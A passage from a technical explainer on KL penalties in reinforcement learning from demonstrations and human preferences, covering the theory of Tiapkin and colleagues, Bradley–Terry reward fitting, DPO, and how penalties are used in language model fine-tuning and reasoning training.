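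Another way to protect what a model has learned is to leave most of it unchanged. *πRL* (2025) initially freezes the part of the model that processes images and language, and trains only the part that produces actions. Training both parts required one-fifth the learning rate and half as many updates per round to be as stable.

### When demonstrations hold the learner back

An imitation loss whose weight never shrinks can limit how good the learner becomes. Suppose an action is a single number a, the reward is −(a − 1)², and every demonstration has a = 0. With an imitation loss of a², the learner maximises −(a − 1)² − a² and settles at a = 0.5. More training will not bring it closer to the best action, a = 1.

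Nair and colleagues address this with a filter that applies the imitation loss only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the learner's own. In the example, an accurate critic would switch the loss off as soon as *a* rose above zero, and the learner could continue to 1. The filter sped up learning with three blocks but had mixed results with taller stacks. The method can work even with quite poor demonstrations. In the sliding task, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, yet the learner still clearly outperformed the clone.

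Gradually weakening the pull toward demonstrations is simpler because it does not require an accurate critic. DAPG does this so that demonstrations do not bias the policy once it matches their performance. *Video PreTraining* reports that a strong KL penalty prevented the network from optimising the reward, while a weak one failed to protect its skills, so the team started with a fairly strong penalty and reduced it by 0.05% per iteration. Poyarkov and colleagues achieved 93% success in the training conditions with a fading penalty, compared with 86% with a constant one.

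Fading out the demonstrations does not prepare a policy for situations that neither the demonstrations nor the practice covered. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) used DAPG to train a policy to move a ball that started within a strip of table 0.3 metres wide. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time within that strip, but only 69% of the time when the strip was widened to 0.5 metres.

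The theory also does not cover a fading penalty, because it keeps λ fixed and measures progress toward a single regularised optimum. Once the penalty is gone, the learner maximises reward alone, and the bound on its distance from the expert's value no longer applies. This is acceptable when the reward measures success accurately, as it does for opening a door or obtaining a diamond pickaxe.

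## What changes when the reward is learned from preferences?

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary as they can for an open door in a simulator, but people can say which of two summaries they prefer. A learner can infer a reward from enough of these comparisons. The inferred reward will be wrong in places, and a learner that maximises it will favour behaviour whose inferred reward is too high. The penalty for departing from the clone therefore also serves to keep the learner among trajectories where the inferred reward is reliable.

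### The clone's two jobs

Tiapkin and colleagues adapt their method to preferences in four steps:

1. Clone the expert from N demonstrations.
2. Play M pairs of episodes with the clone, and ask which episode of each pair is better.
3. Fit a reward to the answers.
4. Practise as before, with the fitted reward in place of the true one and a KL penalty toward the clone.

During practice, the learner runs new episodes to learn the transition probabilities, but it never receives the true reward or any further comparisons.

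The clone generates the episodes that people compare and also serves as the reference policy. The guarantee depends on using the same policy for both, because the comparisons make the fitted reward accurate on trajectories that the clone tends to produce, and the penalty keeps the learner close to those trajectories. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, also collect comparisons before training the policy, but without demonstrations. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that their own method doesn't need to solve a difficult optimisation problem to choose which trajectories to compare, because the clone supplies them.

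### From comparisons to a reward

Fitting a reward requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = σ( r(τ₁) − r(τ₀) ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ depends on the difference in their total rewards, r(τ₁) − r(τ₂). If the difference is 1, people prefer τ₁ 73% of the time. If it is 3, they prefer τ₁ 95% of the time, and if it is 10, 99.995% of the time. Maximum likelihood selects the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable. With S states, A actions and H steps, this means estimating SAH numbers, one for each combination of state, action and step, from preferences between whole trajectories.

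Preferences depend only on differences in reward between trajectories, so they can't be used to detect whether the fitted reward is too high by the same amount on every trajectory. Such a shift is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore measure the error by v, the variance of (true reward − fitted reward) over the clone's trajectories, which constant shifts don't affect. However, if the clone almost always produces the same trajectory, v is close to zero even when the fitted reward is wrong on other trajectories.

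Comparisons are least informative when one trajectory is much better than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer a trajectory that is better by 9 in 99.988% of comparisons and one that is better by 10 in 99.995%, so telling these cases apart takes many comparisons. In the theory, this difficulty is measured by ζ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of σ between −H and H. For the Bradley–Terry model, ζ is 2 + exp(H) + exp(−H).

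| Range of total reward, H | ζ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 485 million |

Tiapkin and colleagues note that a factor exponential in the range of the rewards is unavoidable for general distributions of trajectories, even with linear rewards. This factor, ζ, depends on the range of the total reward, not directly on the number of steps, so a long episode whose total reward lies between 0 and 1 still has a ζ of only 5.

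The printed results are inconsistent about whether the number of comparisons, M, grows with ζ or ζ². The corollary that states the final guarantee requires M to be of order ζSA/ε. The theorem behind it shows that the squared error in the predicted preference probabilities is of order SAH/M. The reward error can be up to ζ times larger than the probability error, so v is of order ζ²SAH/M. The final guarantee requires v to be at most Hε/45, which takes about ζ²SA/ε comparisons.

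For the Bradley–Terry model, however, the smaller count is correct, and it can be proved by sharpening the last step of the proof. The proof bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the true and fitted probabilities, then replaces it with their squared difference. This replacement makes the bound much looser when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. For the probabilities 99.988% and 99.995%, the squared difference is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, but the squared Hellinger distance is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the squared error in the reward is at most about 5ζ times the squared Hellinger distance, so keeping that distance gives a single factor of ζ. For other models of choice, if only the smallest slope is known, the proof gives ζ².

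### Why the learner cannot exploit the errors much

Let V be the value of a policy under the true reward and V̂ its value under the fitted one. As before, e is the expert's shortfall from the best value, and u is the amount by which the learner falls short of the best regularised value, now computed with the fitted reward. Then

V(expert) − V(learner) = [ V̂(expert) − V̂(learner) ] + B,

where B is the amount by which the fitted reward favours the learner over the expert. The argument for observed rewards bounds the part in brackets by u + λ KL(expert ‖ clone). What remains is to bound B.

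The proof compares both policies with the clone, on whose trajectories the reward error is known to be small. For any policy, let K be its trajectory KL from the clone. Its average reward error then differs from the clone's by at most

√(2vK) + HK/3.

If the fitted reward is accurate on the clone's trajectories, v is small, and the reward's error can matter only for a policy that diverges from the clone. The expert diverges little from the clone because cloning worked, so its K is small.

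The second term is essential. In the corrected version of their paper, from June 2024, Tiapkin and colleagues point out that a published inequality without this term is false in one direction, and they prove the version above directly. That direction is the one that matters when the fitted reward overrates a trajectory. Suppose the fitted reward is too high by 1 on one in a hundred of the clone's trajectories and correct on the rest, and the learner produces the overrated ones half the time. The average overestimate rises from 0.01 to 0.50, an increase of 0.49. The learner's divergence from the clone is 1.61, so the first term alone would limit the increase to 0.18. With the second term (using a range of 1 in place of H), the limit is 0.72.

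The learner's own divergence is harder to control, because it depends on the reward error. Since the learner is within u of the best regularised value,

λ KL(learner ‖ clone) ≤ B + e + u + λ KL(expert ‖ clone).

The more the fitted reward favours the learner, the further the learner can afford to move from the clone. The further it moves, the more the fitted reward can favour it. A strong penalty breaks this circle. Substituting the learner's divergence into the bound on B puts a multiple of B on the right-hand side as well. The term HK/3 contributes B × H/(3λ), and the square root contributes the same amount again. If λ is at least H, the two together are at most two thirds of B, so we can move them to the left and solve. The result is

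V* − V(learner) ≤ 3(e + u) + 9v/H + (λ + 4H) KL(expert ‖ clone).

If λ is below H/3, the contribution from HK/3 alone exceeds B and this argument gives no bound. Strictly, the threshold should be 2H, because the difference between two rewards that each lie between 0 and H can range from −H to H. Using 2H changes the constants but not the rates.

### The data the guarantee requires

To make the total at most ε, Tiapkin and colleagues require an expert within ε/15 of the best policy and practice to the same accuracy. They also require enough data to keep each of the remaining terms below ε/5. This takes at least about H²SA/ε demonstrations, besides the comparisons. The penalty strength is again of order Nε/(SAH), which is at least H once there are that many demonstrations, and practice takes

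H⁶S³A²/(Nε²)

episodes, as it does with observed rewards. In linear decision processes, d replaces SA in both data requirements, and the practice rate is again the one for observed rewards.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, these formulas give 8 million demonstrations, 1.8 billion comparisons and 16 billion episodes of practice for the earlier example with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.001. With ζ² in place of ζ, the number of comparisons would be 39 trillion. The expert's total reward, out of a possible 10, would have to be within 0.00007 of the best.

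The requirement that λ be at least H also conflicts with the analysis of UCBVI-Ent+, which requires λ to be at most H. With finitely many states, only λ = H satisfies both. The agent then needs about H⁴S²A/ε episodes of practice, and demonstrations beyond the minimum do not lower this proven bound. The bound for linear processes does not place an upper limit on λ.

A penalty this strong keeps the learned policy close to the clone. Action values lie between 0 and H, so at λ = H the exponential formula can multiply an action's probability by at most e, about 2.7. If the clone takes an action 1% of the time, the regularised optimum takes it at most 2.7% of the time. The total divergence over an episode can't exceed 1, because beyond that the penalty would be larger than any possible gain in reward.

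### Does practice improve on the clone?

With this many demonstrations, a policy cloned from a deterministic expert is again good enough without practice. Tiapkin and colleagues add that if the expert is optimal, an imitation algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues is good enough too. They see the benefit of practice in the remaining case, where the expert is stochastic and slightly suboptimal, because their bound on imitation then gives a loss of order √ε instead of ε.

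But the corollary also assumes that the expert is within ε/15 of optimal, and this turns out to be enough for the clone on its own. Define the cost of an action as the value lost by taking it instead of the best action, with optimal play afterwards. A policy's shortfall is then its average total cost per episode, which for the expert is at most e. For any quantity between 0 and b, the average over the clone's episodes is at most three times the average over the expert's, plus 2b × KL(expert ‖ clone). The total cost of an episode can be larger than H, but we can stop counting when it reaches H, because from then on the clone can lose at most H more. The cost up to that point is at most 2H, and including the remaining loss at most doubles it, so

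V* − V(clone) ≤ 6e + 8H KL(expert ‖ clone).

Under the corollary's conditions, e is at most ε/15 and H KL(expert ‖ clone) is at most ε/20. The clone's shortfall is therefore at most 0.8ε before anyone compares any pairs of episodes, whether or not the expert randomises.

The proof is more useful than the corollary, because a small change makes it apply to experts of any quality. If the learner earns at least as much as the expert, there is nothing to prove. If it earns less, we can drop e from the bound on the learner's divergence, and the rest of the argument gives

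V(expert) − V(learner) ≤ 3u + 9v/H + (λ + 4H) KL(expert ‖ clone).

For a mediocre expert who randomises, this guarantee is stronger than the one for cloning. In the example with 8 million demonstrations, the bound on the clone's loss relative to such an expert is 0.10. With λ = 10, the last term of the new bound is 0.005, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Enough practice and comparisons can make the other two terms as small as we like.

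The advantage comes from the reward, which, if accurate, always moves the learner toward the better action, while the clone's error can go either way. Suppose an expert makes a single choice by flipping a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and a clone trained on 100 demonstrations takes the better action only 45% of the time. With an accurate fitted reward and λ = 1, which equals H here, the learner takes it 69% of the time. The reward more than makes up for the clone's error, even though the penalty is strong.

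### Pessimism instead of a penalty

Most earlier theory deals with errors in the fitted reward by being pessimistic about responses that appear in few comparisons. Suppose people have compared responses A and B thousands of times and found them equally good. They have compared response C only once, against A, and C won, although it is really the worst of the three. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, maximum likelihood gives C a reward of 1 and the others 0. A learner that maximises this reward always chooses C, and further comparisons of A and B will not correct it.

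In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that this kind of failure can occur even though the maximum likelihood estimate converges for linear rewards. Their pessimistic version subtracts a margin based on each estimate's uncertainty, and finds a good policy as long as the comparisons cover one.

A penalty limits the damage without requiring an estimate of uncertainty, but the amount of protection depends on λ. If the reference chooses C 1% of the time, a learner with λ = 1 chooses it 2.7% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the learner chooses C 99.6% of the time, almost as if there were no penalty.

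Pessimism has the advantage when the demonstrator is far from optimal. In *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) consider every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well as the best one, and choose the policy that does best in the worst case over this set. Their guarantee applies to any policy that the data cover, even one much better than the policy that produced the data. But the data must cover whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each state and action separately is not enough, because the comparisons depend only on each trajectory's total reward.

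Coverage of whole trajectories can worsen quickly as the number of steps grows. If the data come from an expert who takes the best action half the time at each of 10 steps, the best trajectory is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely than under the best policy. Given enough comparisons, a pessimistic learner could still find the best policy, but a strong penalty allows no useful guarantee relative to that policy, as the earlier example of such an expert showed. Tiapkin and colleagues note that the lower bound from Zhan and colleagues does not apply to their own method, because the demonstrations keep the learner close to the policy that produced the comparisons. They avoid the coverage requirement by giving up any guarantee for policies far from the clone.

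Pessimism is also harder to compute than a KL penalty. Finding the worst case over a set of reward functions is often impractical outside simple settings, whereas the penalty only adds a term to the reward at each step.

### When is the penalty enough?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that a penalty can replace pessimism, in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They use "greedy sampling" to mean using the fitted reward as it is, with no bonus or deduction for uncertainty. The policy still follows the exponential formula, so it remains random. They study single choices, such as a response to a prompt, with rewards between 0 and 1.

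If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight λ gives each response between exp(−1/λ) and exp(1/λ) times its probability under the reference policy. A response that is common under the optimal policy therefore can't be too rare under the reference. If the fitted reward is accurate on average over the reference's responses, its mean squared error under any policy that is optimal for some reward in this range is at most exp(1/λ) times its mean squared error under the reference. The shortfall in regularised value depends on this squared error, so it falls as one over the number of comparisons.

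For a fixed dataset of comparisons, Wu and colleagues prove that

(6/λ) exp(2/λ + 1) × C ln(n/δ)/ε

comparisons are enough, where n is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from the reference, and equals 1 if the two distributions match exactly. The rate of 1/ε is the same as the best earlier result with pessimism, but the factor in front grows very quickly as λ falls.

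| λ | Largest change in a response's probability | Factor multiplying C ln(n/δ)/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 120 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 1,800 |
| 0.2 | 150 times | 1.8 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 79 billion |

For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the condition λ ≥ H from Tiapkin and colleagues becomes λ ≥ 1, which is the first row of the table. The two analyses use different arguments, but both give a practical guarantee without pessimism only when λ is about as large as the range of the rewards. Wu and colleagues also measure success by the regularised objective. Lowering λ brings that objective closer to reward alone, but it makes the factor grow very large.

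Collecting some of the comparisons later avoids the exponential factor. When the range of rewards is fixed, the two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues needs on the order of D²/λ² + 1/(λε) samples, whether it uses comparisons or observed rewards. D² is a stricter measure of coverage than C because it applies to every prompt and response, but the number of samples grows only polynomially in 1/λ. In the second stage, fresh comparisons correct the learned reward on responses that are common under the new policy but rare under the reference policy.

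Wu and colleagues also analyse a learner that receives a new comparison in every round. It draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference, then refits the reward to all the comparisons so far. Its total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, without the usual exploration bonuses. The penalty itself ensures exploration because it keeps the learner producing every response that the reference produces. The bound again contains a factor of exp(1/λ).

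In simulations with six possible responses and λ = 1, greedy sampling learned at nearly the same rate as methods with two different levels of optimism, although its total shortfall was slightly higher. These conditions favour greedy sampling because no response could become more than 2.7 times rarer than under the reference. The simulations did not test the weak penalties for which the theory predicts problems.

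### Are comparisons harder to learn from than rewards?

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, conclude that for many kinds of preference, learning from preferences is no harder than learning from observed rewards, or only slightly harder. Their learner can request comparisons during practice. It compares each new trajectory with a fixed baseline trajectory several times, and converts the proportion of wins into an approximate reward by inverting σ. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn from this reward, provided it tolerates small errors. This agrees with the result of Tiapkin and colleagues, whose practice rate is the same with comparisons as with observed rewards.

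When the reward is learned from preferences, the main difficulty is collecting enough comparisons rather than enough episodes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, estimating a difference in reward to within about 1 takes roughly 4 comparisons if the two trajectories are equally good, but about 22,000 if their rewards differ by 10. Using a baseline of similar quality to the new trajectories therefore requires far fewer comparisons. Sampling both trajectories from the same clone may also reduce the number needed, but the worst-case factor ζ does not reflect this.

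All of this assumes that a single reward explains people's choices, but no reward can if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For such cases, Wang and colleagues use a two-player game to find a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Wu and colleagues study a version of this game in which each player also incurs a KL penalty for departing from the reference. Greedy sampling still needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, but at λ = 1 the factor multiplying 1/ε is about 95,000, compared with 120 under the Bradley–Terry model.

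## How closely does language model fine-tuning follow this scheme?

Tiapkin and colleagues modelled their preference-based method on the way developers fine-tune language models, so the two procedures match almost step for step.

| In the theory | In language model fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Expert | The people who wrote the example responses |
| Behaviour cloning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Reference policy | The supervised model |
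| Comparisons of the clone's episodes | Human judgements of the supervised model's responses |
| Fitted reward | Reward model |
| Practice with a KL penalty | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |

Developers also penalise each token with the same log ratio that *Demonstration-Regularized RL* applies at each step. The theory's numerical conditions fit language models much less well than its procedure does.

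### How the procedure developed

The penalty was in use before the supervised stage took on its present role. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. People chose the best of four responses to each prompt. Most of the summarising models used no demonstrations, because their reference policy was trained only to predict web text.

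In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used demonstrations as the theory does. They fine-tuned models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on existing summaries of Reddit posts. Reinforcement learning then started from the supervised model, with a penalty for diverging from it. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) credits the instruction-following models of Ouyang and colleagues (2022) with popularising this sequence.

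### What text makes simpler

UCBVI-Ent+ uses all its episodes to estimate transition probabilities, because a learner in a game or on a robot has to find out where its actions lead. Language model fine-tuning doesn't require these estimates, since the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. Once the reward model is fixed, reinforcement learning requires only computation and no further information from the outside world.

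Text therefore doesn't require the practice episodes that the bound counts. The bound would be useless here in any case, because it grows as the cube of the number of states. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length that Ziegler and colleagues used in their style tasks. Neural networks avoid this problem by generalising from one text to another. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human comparisons for the style tasks and collected up to 60,000 for summarising. When they simulated the human judgements with a known reward, training on 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the reward itself.

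The second simplification is that the reward model scores only complete responses. Since no reward arrives along the way, and the penalties on the tokens add up to the penalty on the whole response, we can treat the response as one action, which turns the problem into a contextual bandit. For a prompt x and a response y, the exponential formula then gives the optimal policy directly:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x).

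Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly, because it is a sum over every possible response, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it intractable. But one can draw many responses from the reference and reweight them by exp(r/λ). Ziegler and colleagues used this to check how close reinforcement learning came to the optimum in a test with a smaller model and a known reward. A significant gap remained after two million continuations, the number in their main experiments, but longer training largely closed it.

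In the theory, u stands for this gap, and the guarantee requires it to be small. The check takes roughly exp(KL) samples per prompt, so it soon becomes impractical as the policy moves away from the reference. A divergence of 8 requires about 3,000 samples, and a divergence of 20 requires about 485 million. Developers therefore can't easily find out whether practice is nearly complete for a policy that has moved far.

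### Direct preference optimisation

The exponential formula takes a reward and gives the optimal policy. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used it in reverse to train a policy on comparisons directly, a method they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ ln( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ) + λ ln Z(x).

Every policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference is therefore optimal for some reward. The unknown Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. If people preferred response w to response l, the difference in reward is λm, where

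m = ln( p(w | x) / q(w | x) ) − ln( p(l | x) / q(l | x) ).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that preference is σ(λm). DPO chooses the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable, which means minimising the average of

−ln σ(λm).

Suppose the reference gives responses A and B equal probability, and people prefer A in 60% of many comparisons. The loss is lowest when σ(λm) = 0.6, so λm = ln 1.5. At λ = 1, the policy favours A by 1.5 to 1, as people do. At λ = 0.1, it favours A by 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. A weak penalty therefore turns a slight human preference into near certainty in the model. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward and then finding the exact regularised optimum would give the same result.

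DPO needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no new samples from the policy during training. Zhao notes that each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to λ(1 − σ(λm)), so it shrinks as the policy comes to match the preference judgement.

The practice shortfall u in the earlier guarantee is zero, because any DPO policy is exactly optimal for the reward it implies. The guarantee then depends on whether that implied reward is accurate on the clone's responses and stays within the assumed range, H. The DPO loss ensures neither. If people compared A with B only once and chose A, the loss keeps falling as m grows, however large λ is. Zhao describes a variant, IPO, that prevents this by targeting a fixed margin between the two responses. The DPO loss also stays the same if both responses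 become ten times less likely, so it doesn't control which other responses gain the lost probability.

Brown and colleagues apply the same inversion to each token rather than to the whole response. Their method, KL-regularised Q-learning, sets a token's action value to λ ln(p/q) plus a learned state value, and still uses a reward model and new samples. They compared it with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, on summarising and dialogue. The two methods did about equally well on the penalised objective, but a separate language model used as a judge picked the new method's responses more often, so two policies can be equally close to the regularised optimum and still differ in quality.

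### How strong is the penalty in practice?

The guarantee for preference-based learning requires λ to be at least H, the range of the total reward. This is a severe restriction on how far a language model may move. For a given prompt, let the rewards of all responses lie between r_min and r_min + H. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/λ) under the reference, so it is at least exp(r_min/λ). Hence

p(y | x) / q(y | x) = exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x) ≤ exp(H/λ).

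When λ is at least H, the right-hand side is at most e, about 2.7. By the same argument, no response can become more than 2.7 times less likely. The limit applies to a complete response, whether it has 10 tokens or 1,000.

The KL divergence from the reference has an even tighter limit. As 1/λ increases from zero, the divergence of the optimal policy grows at a rate of 1/λ times the variance of its reward. The variance of a quantity with range H is at most H²/4, so adding up the growth gives

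KL(optimum ‖ reference) ≤ H²/(8λ²),

which is at most 0.125 when λ is at least H.

In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues deliberately let the policy move much further. They adjusted λ during training to reach a divergence of 6 for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, which are 48 and 80 times the limit. At a divergence of 10, a typical response from the trained model is about 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the reference.

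These divergences put an upper bound on λ, even if we don't know the scale of the reward. If training improved the penalised objective, the gain in reward must have exceeded λ × KL. The gain can't exceed H, so λ was below H/10 in the sentiment task and below H/6 in the other. Similarly, any model that improves its penalised score and ends with a KL of more than 1 from its reference was trained with a smaller λ than the guarantee allows.

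Ziegler and colleagues kept λ fixed for summarising. They also rescaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over the reference's responses, which makes their values of λ interpretable. They don't give the full range of the reward, so the table shows the factor exp(H/λ) for two possible ranges.

| Setting | λ | Largest factor if rewards span 1 standard deviation | If they span 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
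| News articles | 0.1 | 22,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Reddit posts | 0.03 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁵⁷ |
| Minimum λ in the theory | H | 2.7 | 2.7 |

If the rewards span four standard deviations, the guarantee requires a λ of at least 4, which is 40 times the value used for news articles and 133 times the value used for Reddit posts. The factors in the table are upper bounds, and a response can't reach its bound if that would push its probability above 1. They still show that penalties this weak allow almost any change to the policy. The proof that a learner can't exploit errors in the fitted reward therefore doesn't apply to these runs.

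How far a model moves also depends on when training stops. Ziegler and colleagues report that runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Each reward has only one regularised optimum, so unless the runs' reward models differed, some must have stopped before reaching it. To make runs comparable, the team raised λ when the divergence was above its target and lowered it when below, by at most 2% per update. In the theory, by contrast, λ is fixed and determines the divergence.

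These settings date from 2019 and come from one small model, so they are not a guide to the values developers choose today.

### Which other assumptions fail?

The guarantee also requires demonstrators whose responses are close to the best possible. Developers usually hope to do better than their demonstrators, and by human judgement they sometimes succeed. People preferred the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). If the difference in reward was the same in every comparison, it was 0.45 under the Bradley–Terry model, so the demonstrators were at least 0.45 below the best policy. The theory requires demonstrators within ε/15 of optimal, so ε would have to be at least 6.7. The guarantee would then be worthless, because a policy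 6.7 below the best would lose to it in 99.9% of comparisons.

Ziegler and colleagues report much larger margins over human summaries, with labellers preferring the models' summaries in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. These results are less convincing because labellers also preferred a copy of the first three sentences to the human summaries, in 97% and 89% of cases. The trained models had learned to copy whole sentences too, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

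The version of the bound for mediocre experts doesn't solve the problem, because the learner only has to match those experts. If a better policy replaces the expert, the bound includes a term of at least 5H times that policy's divergence from the clone, so it becomes uninformative once the divergence reaches 0.2.

The guarantee also assumes that the reference accurately clones the demonstrators. Developers may change the clone on purpose, as Ziegler and colleagues did by lowering its temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. At the temperature of 0.5 they used for news articles, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.99 and 0.01. If the original probabilities matched the demonstrators exactly, this change creates a divergence of 0.13 from demonstrator to reference. Over a 75-token summary made up of such choices, the divergence would total 9.5. The samples may well be better,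 but the reference is no longer close to the demonstrators in the sense the theory requires.

The fitted reward must also be accurate on the clone's own responses, which is why the theory takes all comparisons from the clone. In practice, the compared responses often come from several models. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries from various policies, and Zhao lists earlier checkpoints, adversarial generators and human writers as other possible sources of rejected responses. If such data contain few of the clone's typical responses, the reward model may be inaccurate on them.

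Collecting comparisons from later versions of the policy also departs from the theory, but it can make the reward model more useful. Ziegler and colleagues first took all comparisons from the initial model, as the theory does. In a second approach, they kept collecting comparisons from the current policy and retrained the reward model 19 times. The two approaches showed no clear difference in the style tasks. In summarisation, labellers preferred the second approach's summaries in about 65% of cases, although the team warns that training runs vary considerably. The two-stage method of Zhao, Ye and colleagues, described earlier, gives a theoretical reason to expect a benefit.

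The theory also treats each judgement as a noisy reading of one true reward. Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another on the best of four responses only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. Random noise only increases the number of comparisons needed. But if the labellers consistently want something different from the developers, more comparisons will not bring the fitted reward closer to what the developers want.

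Even an accurate reward may cover only part of the goal. In the style tasks, labellers judged style, while Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The guarantee defines success by the reward alone and treats the penalty only as a drawback. On these tasks, however, a policy with a higher reward and a larger divergence could perform worse.

The theory uses one fixed reference, but a developer can replace the reference with the latest policy and continue training. If the reward model stays the same, each round multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), so k rounds lead to the same optimal policy as a single round with a penalty of λ/k. Ten rounds at λ = H can therefore make a response up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the original clone, even though each round satisfies the condition on λ.

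## Does the penalty still help in training language models?

Since 2025, developers have used rewards computed by a program to train many language models to reason. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs its code on test cases, and typically gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. This removes the need to fit a reward model, which was one of the main reasons for the KL penalty. Some developers have dropped the penalty, while others keep a very weak one and periodically replace the reference model with the current model. Developers of leading reasoning models have disclosed little about their methods, so most of the public evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

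### Recipes without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an open recipe for training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *DAPO* removes GRPO's usual KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary.

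The trained model solved 50% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. The published breakdown attributes all 20 percentage points of the gain to five other changes, such as skipping problems that the model always or never solves, so the result does not show that removing the penalty helped.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a fuller argument for dropping the penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. With a learned reward, the penalty keeps the learner where the reward model is accurate, but a rule that checks the final answer doesn't become less accurate as the learner moves away. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation used by the reference model. Their recipe brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight processors, but they assumed λ = 0 throughout, so this result doesn't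 test the penalty either. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models to write very long answers, follows *DAPO* in omitting the penalty.

These recipes still restrain the model by clipping, as PPO does. With the usual setting, once a token's probability has risen by 20% since the last round of sampling, raising it further doesn't improve the objective. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 in one round, whereas the limit for a token at 0.9 is above 1 and has no effect. *DAPO* found that GRPO's answers soon became nearly identical, and raised the limit to 28% to give unlikely tokens more room. The increases compound, so at 28% per round a token could go from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 16 rounds.

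Both recipes start from models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. A penalty would therefore keep them close to a general predictor of text, not to a model trained to imitate demonstrations, so their success is little evidence about a penalty toward demonstrations. However, Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data for Qwen's mathematics models already included questions paired with answers, which would make those models partly imitators of demonstrations.

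### A weak penalty and a moving reference

In the NVIDIA report *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that dropping the penalty suits models that have not yet been fine-tuned. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and kept a penalty with λ = 0.0001. They trained the model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours.

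In this comparison, GRPO without a penalty soon concentrated on a narrow range of outputs and stayed there. The weak penalty reduced this narrowing, as did looser clipping and an entropy bonus that switched on when variety fell too low. The final recipe combined the penalty with looser clipping.

The penalty did not keep long runs stable on its own. When the team extended the first run, scores on programming problems fell sharply. In other cases progress stalled and the divergence from the reference suddenly rose. To fix these problems, the team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, cleared the optimiser's internal state, and continued training. Over eight runs, average scores rose by about 15% in mathematics, 14% in coding and 55% in logic puzzles, although part of the gain in logic puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format. Because each reset also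 cleared the optimiser's state, and the team often changed the data or other settings too, the results don't show how much the new reference contributed.

Surprisingly, even such a weak penalty has an effect. When the reward is 0 or 1, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/λ). The table shows the accuracy of the regularised optimum on an easy and a hard problem.

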